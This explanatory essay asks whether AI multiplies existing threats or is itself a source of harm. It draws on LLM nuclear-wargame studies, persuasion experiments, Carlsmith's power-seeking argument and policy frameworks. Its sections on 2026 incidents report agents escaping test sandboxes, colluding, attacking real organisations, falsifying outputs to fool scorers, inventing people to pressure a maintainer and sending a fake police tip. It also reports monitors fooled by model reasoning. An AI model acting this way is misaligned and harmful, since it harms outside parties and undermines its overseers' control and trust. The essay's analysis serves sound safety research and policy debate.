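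Leaders may also trust AI too much. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, thought governments were more likely to use AI as an adviser than to let it act alone. But an official who approves an AI's proposals with little thought has in effect handed over the decision. The researchers pointed to signs of such over-reliance in other settings but did not test for it in officials. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. A government could technically keep that promise while relying heavily on AI to tell it what the enemy is doing.

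AI could also make governments less sure of their nuclear deterrent, which works only if enough weapons would survive an attack for the country to strike back. Suppose a country hides ten missile launchers, and its enemy has a 50% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all ten is about 0.1%. If AI that searches satellite images raised the chance for each launcher to 90%, the chance of finding all ten would be about 35%. In a crisis, the country might fire early for fear of losing its launchers, even if the enemy's software worked badly, because the country would have no way to check how well it worked.

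Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a similar point about computer networks, where better access to a rival's secrets could make a first strike more likely. Governments may also have a reason to give up control on purpose. Payne describes experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system can be more believable, because fewer people can call it off.

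### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have had language models play national leaders in simulated crises, because nobody has observed a nuclear crisis in which leaders took advice from one. In each simulation by Rivera and colleagues, a single model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (an invasion, a cyber attack and a neutral start) and ran each combination ten times.

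No model significantly de-escalated over the two weeks, and all of them built up their armed forces, although they could have chosen to disarm. Nuclear attacks were rare. In the neutral scenario, they made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's. The figure was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. That model justified one attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

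The study's escalation score is easy to misread because it adds up actions, so it rises when a model takes more of them. In the neutral scenario, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 and Llama-2-Chat 4.44, but GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions. None of GPT-4's actions were violent, while about 2.6% of Llama-2-Chat's were. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, and all five models are now obsolete. The gap between GPT-4-Base and the others is probably the most durable result, since it suggests that training affects how readily a model escalates.

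Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

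At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller battlefield weapons) in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind that destroys cities. The table shows the percentage of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or worse | Strategic threat or worse | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
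| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Nuclear moves seldom deterred opponents, who stepped back after only 25% of them. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Payne called the results "sobering" in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*.

GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in its four open-ended games against the other models, and it lost all four. When the games had a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every one and won six of eight against the same rivals. The deadline fixed a last turn, after which a losing player had nothing more to lose, whereas real leaders seldom know which turn is the last. It also did not give the model less time to think, so these results are not evidence about the effects of shortened decision time.

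The figures for all-out war need particular care because two of the three all-out wars resulted from accidents built into the game. Payne's game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more drastic one, and the opponent couldn't tell. Both accidents changed moves by GPT-5.2. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, an accident could push a move up by one to three steps, on a ladder with only nine steps above the point where accidents began. This is a fair objection to the last column of the table, but it applies less to the rest, because GPT-5.2 had already chosen a widened nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other. The roles may be a more serious problem. Payne gave one side a risk-tolerant leader, and some of the scenarios warned a player that its opportunity might not come again.

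### Two per cent or ninety-five

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, got a much calmer result. They had eight models advise real nuclear-armed states in 76 crisis scenarios from a larger set on nuclear policy, and asked each question five times. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers on these crises, but between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model, recommended either threatening or using them.

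Much of the difference from Payne's 95% arises because Payne counted whole games, each with many decisions. An average game had about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one use. Differences in study design probably explain the rest of the gap. Payne's models remembered earlier betrayals, could lose territory and had several kinds of nuclear strike to choose from, while Jensen's answered one question at a time from a list of five options. A real crisis also involves repeated decisions, so a small chance of disaster in each one can add up to a much larger overall risk.

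The benchmark also gives a good reason not to trust a single answer. A model gave the same recommendation in all five runs on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an official who asked only once might receive advice to threaten nuclear war without learning that another run would have recommended a non-nuclear option. Consistency doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

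Models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and the models often reasoned from them. They also cite Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) for the finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

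AI advice could also make a war more destructive without making it more likely. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports 90 simulated crises with three models. All three models chose civilian targets in breach of the laws of war, and the rate of these breaches ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. The models' average tolerance for civilian casualties, on a measure taken from military planning, rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

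### What a game between models cannot show

Wargames are usually run to find out how people think under pressure. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models produce data about language models and little about human leaders. They also doubt that the models' escalation should surprise anyone. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat. Governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because a threat that sounds doubtful doesn't deter. They discuss their doubts in private meetings, and models can't learn from unpublished records.

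This explanation is plausible but untested, and even if it is correct, the models are no safer as advisers. A model that has learned an exaggerated picture of nuclear resolve could pass it on to an official who asks for options.

None of these studies can show how much AI multiplies the risk of war. That would require comparing the chance of war when governments use AI with the chance when they don't, which is impossible in a game where models play every leader. The closest evidence comes from a simulated crisis between America and China, in which Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts. Jensen and colleagues report that the models' responses could be more aggressive. But governments wouldn't simply replace officials with a model; officials would read its advice, argue about it and perhaps ignore it. A better test would give some teams of officials an AI adviser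 and others none, much as researchers did with novices in a laboratory, and see which teams escalated more.

### When people cannot agree on the facts

Governments need the public to believe them about a disease before people will stay at home or accept a vaccine, and they need some agreement about the climate before they can pass laws on emissions. In a military crisis, a faked video could persuade one side that the other had attacked. A real video might not help either, because people who know that fakes exist can dismiss real evidence as fake, a problem researchers call the "liar's dividend".

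False information does more harm when the response is already close to failing. Suppose each person with a disease would infect four others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine protects completely. If 80% of people accept the vaccine, each case leads to 0.8 new cases and the outbreak dies out. If false stories reduce acceptance to 70%, each case leads to 1.2 new cases and the outbreak grows. In a country where acceptance would have been 95%, the same ten-point drop means each case leads to 0.6 new cases, and the outbreak still dies out. Climate researchers found a similar pattern with drought.

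To have this effect, AI must change what people believe, and there is now good evidence that it can, at least in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy questions in writing with either an AI model or a human. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

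The advantage seems to come from volume. AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached against it for eight hours. Persuasion also correlated more closely with the number of factual claims in a conversation than with the number of accurate claims. Listeners were poor at noticing the difference, as the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

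AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to give away money. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later, though, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

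Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI can persuade willing listeners, but they did not study whether it can change an election result. The typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers paid people to take part. If 2% of an electorate had such a conversation, average agreement across all voters would move by about a quarter of a point at first and by less than a twentieth of a point some months later. The other party could also use the same software. The researchers note that reaching people often matters more than how persuasive each message is, and that voters' existing opinions and limited attention have long made lasting change hard.

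Herbert Lin, a member of the Doomsday Clock's board, shares the board's view that false information makes nuclear war and climate change more dangerous. In 2019 he also argued that corrupted information is an existential threat in its own right. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen summarise his position as saying that it could lead to a world like George Orwell's *1984*, in which truth no longer means anything. If he is right, false information would have an m above 1 for other threats and an s above zero in the formula used earlier.

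The claim about amplification requires only that some decisions turn out worse, and the COVID-19 pandemic offers plausible examples. The claim about truth itself is much harder to support, because an existential catastrophe must be nearly permanent, and several countries have recovered from decades of state propaganda. But no past government had software that could argue separately with every citizen, so history may be a weak guide.

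### From a news feed to a pandemic

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wanted to show that AI could raise existential risk even if it never reaches general intelligence, meaning roughly human ability across all kinds of task. Their paper came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and they were thinking mostly of the AI that decides what people see on social media. Their diagram links existing and near-term AI to sources of existential risk through relations among states, companies and citizens, and through social media and computer security.

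One path runs from AI through social media to a pandemic. Its links have very uneven support:

- AI decides which posts people see, and companies tune it to hold their attention. This is well documented, because it is how the business works.
- Posts that hold attention are often angry or false, so more people come to believe false things and distrust officials. There is evidence for this, but it is hard to separate the software's effect from people's own taste for such posts. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen themselves write only that social media has "arguably" driven the breakdown of shared understanding in the United States.
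- People with false beliefs refuse masks or vaccines. Conspiracy theories about vaccines did spread widely during COVID-19. How many people refused because of something an algorithm had shown them is much less certain.
- The disease spreads further and kills more people. Given enough refusals, this follows from ordinary epidemiology.
- The pandemic destroys humanity's long-term potential. This is conjecture. COVID-19 came nowhere near it, and the step needs a far deadlier disease, which AI's effect on social media does not supply.

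The path is reasonable evidence that AI can worsen an epidemic, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because almost all of that risk depends on the last step.

Relations between states have the most arrows in the diagram. An AI arms race could lead to war, encourage the development of biological weapons, lead developers to skimp on safety and draw money away from addressing other dangers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count this as affecting five of their six sources of risk and suggest that researchers give it priority, though they admit that the comparison is crude. The number of arrows does not measure the strength of the effects, and one strong effect could matter more than five weak ones.

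AI also directly adds a little to climate change, the original threat multiplier, rather than acting only through arms races or false beliefs. Training AI uses electricity, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate of 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide for a single language model of the time.

### A multiplier below one

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen say that they set AI's benefits aside and did not try to work out its net effect. That was reasonable for a short paper, but it makes the diagram as one-sided as one that showed only AI's helpful effects, so it cannot show whether AI raises total risk.

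Several of the uses of AI that can cause harm can also help. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them. In their own experiments, some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders. Much ordinary political advocacy is misleading too, so AI's effect depends on whether it is better or worse than the material it replaces. Panda and Reddie think language models could help people design richer wargames, which might better prepare leaders for a crisis. A warning system that recognised false alarms more reliably would reduce the chance of war by mistake.

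The net multiplier for a threat combines all of these effects. As an invented example, if false information from AI raised expected deaths from epidemics by 20%, and earlier detection with AI cut them by 30%, the multiplier would be 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.84. AI would be what Ord calls a security factor for epidemics. No study has measured both the harmful and the helpful effects of AI on any threat.

AI could have a net risk multiplier below one and still make a particular danger much worse. Suppose a country has a 4% risk of a disastrous epidemic and a 1% risk of a disastrous war. If AI multiplies the first by 0.8 and the second by 1.5, the total falls from 5% to 4.7%, even though a disastrous war has become 50% more likely.

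## Where AI itself is the source of harm

The main objection to calling AI a threat multiplier is that an AI system may start harm where there was no threat to amplify. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, although nobody had wanted them to. The damage was small, and people had made serious mistakes beforehand, so these cases don't prove that AI could cause a catastrophe by itself. But they make it hard to argue that AI only worsens existing threats.

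### A drought doesn't try another route

Unlike a drought, an AI agent has a goal, at least in the thin sense that somebody gave it a task and it keeps working on it. It chooses its own steps, which may include steps nobody asked for. If someone blocks one route, it can look for another, whereas a drought doesn't respond when farmers dig a deeper well.

This changes how much protection a partial defence gives. Suppose a company's staff have fixed 19 of the 20 weak points in its network. A random fault equally likely to strike any of the 20 does damage 5% of the time, but an agent that can try all 20 will always find the unfixed one. Engineers can build a sea wall to withstand all but the rarest storms because a storm's path doesn't depend on where the wall is weak.

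AI agents are also harder to predict. The book chapter *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* quotes the climate scientist Kate Marvel on the difficulty of predicting people. She knows which physical laws every air molecule must obey, but she says there is "no equivalent for human beings", who are "the greatest uncertainty in climate change". Agents are closer to people in this respect, because a developer can read every number inside a model and still not know what it will do when its task turns out to be impossible.

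Something doesn't need aims to be the source of harm, though, and having them doesn't make it the source. A heat wave has no aims but is a direct source of harm. An agent that a spy sends into a ministry's network chooses many of its own steps, but it multiplies an existing threat. Which role AI played depends on whether the harm would have happened if nobody had been hostile.

Security vocabulary makes it easy to overlook the possibility that AI itself is the source of harm. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) avoids the usual term "threat modeling" because it implies "the presence of a threat actor", and some AI risks don't clearly have one. Chin prefers "hazard", meaning a potential source of harm, and applies the word to a model's capabilities. A chemical plant is a hazard in this sense even if nobody who works there intends any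 harm.

### The argument for catastrophic misalignment

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave one of the clearest versions of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered AI systems that make plans, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch you off. A system with the wrong goal therefore has a reason to gain power and resist correction, even if nobody gave it a hostile aim.

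Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier claims were true.

| Claim | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% |
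| Some systems do seek power in this way, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Like Ord's one in ten, these figures are judgments that nobody can check. But none of the six claims mentions a hostile person, a war or a terrorist group. If the argument is right, the risk therefore belongs in s, the term for direct sources in the earlier formula.

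The first two claims are less controversial than they were in 2022, because several companies now say they are trying to build systems of roughly this kind. The third is still disputed. Critics point out that customers want software that does what they mean, so developers have a commercial reason to solve the problem. Defenders reply that a system could do what people mean in every test and then behave differently in a situation no test covered. Critics of the fifth claim doubt that people would fail to notice and stop such a system long before it took over. The incidents of 2026 are mostly relevant to the third and fourth claims, although they caused far less than a trillion dollars in damage.

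### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later investigated the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total.

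The agents obtained limited private data and the credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but OpenAI's customers lost no data.

The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face for a rather petty reason, mainly to learn how the test was scored. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. Most already had the right answer by cheating, but they believed that the scoring software would check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

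Some agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Another paused because it recognised that its task didn't cover harming real systems. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as permission. Successive storms in a climate disaster don't influence each other in any comparable way.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI tools they called "often-unreliable" to read most of the evidence, so their counts are approximate. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues wrote that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

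OpenAI's own failures were considerable. It ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and without the software it used elsewhere to monitor agents' reasoning. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

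After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. In this case the AI was the source of the harm, and the missing safeguards were the multiplier, the role usually given to AI.

### Anthropic changes its mind

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three real organisations. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests.

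Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three models that attacked real systems during evaluations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but carried on, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used what it obtained from one to get into a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it realised that its target was real.

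In July Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It revised that view in September, after finding a fourth incident, from January 2026, and studying the first three more closely. It now blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence to justify continuing. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when they made the evidence unambiguous. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued in most replays.

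The two accounts imply different things about AI's role. If the models honestly mistook the world for a simulation, someone else's error led them to cause harm. But if they saw evidence that the world was real and talked themselves into continuing, they were partly responsible for the harm. The September account is more convincing because Anthropic tested what the models did when the evidence changed instead of accepting their stated reasons.

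Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The OpenAI case is less reassuring on both points. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might help the group, a small-scale example of Carlsmith's point about power being useful. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined also contained small falsifications, which agents had made in the hope of fooling the scoring software.

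### Nineteen actions in Britain

The *Incident Report* from Britain's AISI covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026, with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to find out what the models could do at their most capable. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

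Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how often such actions would happen elsewhere, because most of the actions came from a single line of activity, and one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but thought that several attempts had come close to succeeding and had failed because people were vigilant.

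AISI admitted that its own choices had contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible to solve without going beyond it. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent did similar things in other runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

AISI (2026) returned to the incident on 23 October to examine how alignment failures had contributed. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), researchers placed Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the exercise. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that the attack rate didn't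 fall when researchers specified that the target was a real person unconnected to the test.

Other models seem to have the same fault to a lesser degree. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The targets in all such replays really are simulated, so a model that says so is right. But a model that reaches this answer by bad reasoning could also reach it when the targets are real, so Järviniemi and colleagues are probably right to count the behaviour as evidence.

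All these agents had instructions to hack something, and Anthropic suggested in September that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. Two cases it published on 9 October weaken that argument slightly, because neither model had a hacking task. According to the Japanese site ITmedia, in *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Claude model working on a scientific analysis got an error from a university's online tool, found a weakness in the site and ran its calculation on the university's server. Another model sent an invented sighting to a police tip line about an unsolved murder. Business Today's *Anthropic restricts Claude web access after model submits fake police tip* identifies the force as Philadelphia's. The police system classed the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it. The consequences were trivial, and misusing a web form is much less serious than inventing people to deceive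 a programmer.

### Which role did AI play?

AI was a direct source of harm in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's and AISI's incidents. All of these would have happened even without any spies or criminals.

People had told the agents to hack something and had put them where they could reach the wrong target. That bears on who is responsible for the harm, but "threat multiplier" is a claim about where the threat came from. If a farmer trains a dog to attack and then leaves the gate open, the farmer is to blame when it bites the postman, but it would be odd to say that the dog had multiplied an existing threat to the postman.

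In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls what happened "genie behavior". This is a better name than "rogue AI", which suggests a system that has turned against its makers. In the old stories, a person makes the wish, and the trouble comes from how the genie carries it out. So far, people have observed agents doing harmful things to complete tasks that people gave them. "Rogue AI" was in the title of the Senate hearing on "AI Agent Attacks" at which METR's president, Chris Painter, testified on 30 September. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, asked instead for "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed".

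Of the three sets of incidents, AI contributed least to the early stages of Anthropic's, where people had given the models false information about their surroundings. It contributed more to OpenAI's, where agents got around barriers that their developers had put up. AISI's worst case is perhaps the clearest example of AI as the source of harm, because open internet access allowed Mythos 5 to reach a stranger but does not explain why it decided to deceive him.

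### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a much calmer view of AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. An invention has to become a product, and then organisations have to change how they work, before it has much effect. They expect this process to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

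They answer the misalignment argument by saying that nobody would give a system great power before it had proved reliable in less important work. A machine that followed its instructions so literally that it destroyed the world would have failed at many smaller jobs first. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and would rather rely on ordinary engineering precautions, such as limited access, monitoring and fail-safes, than on aligning the model itself.

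Much of what happened in 2026 fits this view. Agents did harm where precautions were missing, and OpenAI's monitoring would have caught them if it had been running. A careful human reviewer stopped the worst of AISI's cases. The incidents were also the kind of early, limited failure that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect before anything worse. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, agreed that it was a warning but said it "might be the last one we get".

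But slow adoption, a premise of this view, gives little protection if the harm happens before a model goes on sale, and all the intrusions described here came from tests. AISI itself warned that harm may come from capable agents in research settings as well as from the misuse of public models. Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had already disputed the premise of slow adoption in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), arguing that people had taken up chatbots quickly even in work such as medicine and law.

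Monitoring may also be less dependable for AI than for an ordinary machine, because a model's reasoning can mislead the monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or serious recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also concluded that the model was in a simulation. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour reliably, so the evidence so far supports using several kinds of monitor rather than giving up on monitoring.

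Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are entirely right that AI is a normal technology, it is more than a threat multiplier, because normal technologies cause accidents. A chemical plant can explode without anyone attacking it. They disagree with Carlsmith about how large s could become, but after 2026 it is difficult to argue that s is zero.

### Cases that mix the roles

A misaligned AI system might cause a catastrophe by exploiting existing dangers. For example, it might deceive one nuclear power into believing that another was about to attack. Suppose the risk of nuclear war from ordinary causes is 1%, and such a system adds another percentage point. If diplomats then halve the risk from ordinary causes, the total falls from 2% to 1.5%. If the system were instead a multiplier that doubled the ordinary risk, the total would fall to 1%.

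That calculation assumes the system can deceive friendly governments as easily as hostile ones. Better relations would probably help somewhat, so the true figure would lie between the two. Getting rid of the weapons would remove both parts of the risk. Someone who calls AI a threat multiplier here would therefore be right that the weapons matter, but wrong to assume that the war has to begin with the rivalry.

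A hostile user can also lose control of an agent. Suppose a criminal sends an agent to rob one company, and it decides on its own to break into five others to reach its target. AI multiplied the threat to the first company. But the criminal had no intentions towards the other five, so it would be a mistake to estimate the danger to them from his intentions.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk: Decisive and Accumulative* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, usually a takeover by a very powerful AI system, as Carlsmith and others fear. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and economic disruption. These harms interact and gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until a shock it would once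 have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Calling AI a threat multiplier would completely misidentify the source of the harm in a decisive takeover that relied on no existing conflict. In the accumulative case, the mistake is partly to overlook how the risk compounds over time. Suppose the yearly risk of collapse starts at 0.1%, and the damage from AI raises it by a tenth every year. Comparing one year with the next would give a multiplier of only 1.1, but after 20 years the risk would be almost seven times what it was at the start.

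Accumulative risk is hard to test, because almost any social problem could be one of the small harms, and societies often recover from several at once. Ord's worry about linking every cause to human survival applies here too. But if Kasirzadeh's account is right, AI would have created some of the weaknesses and then made their effects worse. "Threat multiplier" could describe the final stage, when a pandemic or a war strikes a society that can no longer cope. It would be the wrong term for the years before that, because using it would mean counting damage done by AI as part of the baseline.

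## What the choice of words changes in policy

If AI only multiplies existing threats, governments can limit the harm without interfering in how companies build it. They can reduce those threats, which also reduces what AI adds to them, and restrict the uses that most help hostile people. If AI can also start the harm, governments have to deal with how developers train, test and release their systems as well.

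| Danger | If AI multiplies the threat | If AI starts the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a computer network | Patch the network, arrest criminals, ban their accounts | Keep agents in training off the internet, monitor them, shut them down when they attack |
| Pandemic | Secure laboratories, screen orders for DNA, block questions about making viruses | Require a person's approval before an agent orders materials or runs equipment |
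| Nuclear war | Keep hotlines open, reduce arsenals | Keep AI out of warning systems until it has proved reliable |

Some of these measures work in either case. A patched network keeps out both a criminal and a stray agent. But arresting criminals doesn't protect anyone from an agent that attacks on its own initiative, and neither does a filter that the developer has switched off for a test.

Police forces, hospitals and network owners pay most of the cost of the measures in the middle column, while AI developers pay most of the cost of those in the last. A company that doesn't want inspectors in its training centres therefore has a reason to prefer "threat multiplier". This incentive doesn't tell us much about what companies believe, though. By the end of 2026, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for common limits on development.

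### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of capability. Two of them, help with biological or chemical weapons and help with cyber attacks, are mainly misuse risks. The third is AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research, which could make AI harder to control even if nobody intends harm.

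OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds that come close to the distinction between a multiplier and a new threat. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

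But a new route to harm may still depend on a hostile person. OpenAI put the warning signs that a model might cause harm by itself in a separate group of "research" categories. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), these included whether a model can hide its abilities, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent a shutdown.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Threat multipliers can count as "net new" because the framework includes harm that people could already do, if AI lets them do it at a new scale or lower cost, or lets a new kind of attacker do it. The last criterion probably excludes more of them, because the slow build-up of damage that Kasirzadeh describes is neither instantaneous nor, at most stages, beyond repair.

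The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out a more practical gap, which is that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about a Critical model. High capability did trigger safeguards. In biology these protected against theft and misuse, and in cyber they probably also covered misalignment when OpenAI used a model widely inside the company. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model.

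Legislators in California and the European Union had already asked for companies to address a broader set of risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations there, and the framework covers loss of control as well as cyber attacks, weapons and harmful manipulation.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI responded to Astra and to the break-in at Hugging Face by slowing its own training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training that month.

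Astra's hacking skill could make it a threat multiplier if criminals get hold of it, or a threat in its own right if it attacks something by itself. The second could happen even before its release.

OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly and monitored more of what its agents did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for an hour even if everything worked as planned, whereas during the Hugging Face attack one agent gave another a six-minute deadline. This makes limiting what agents can reach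 at least as important as monitoring them.

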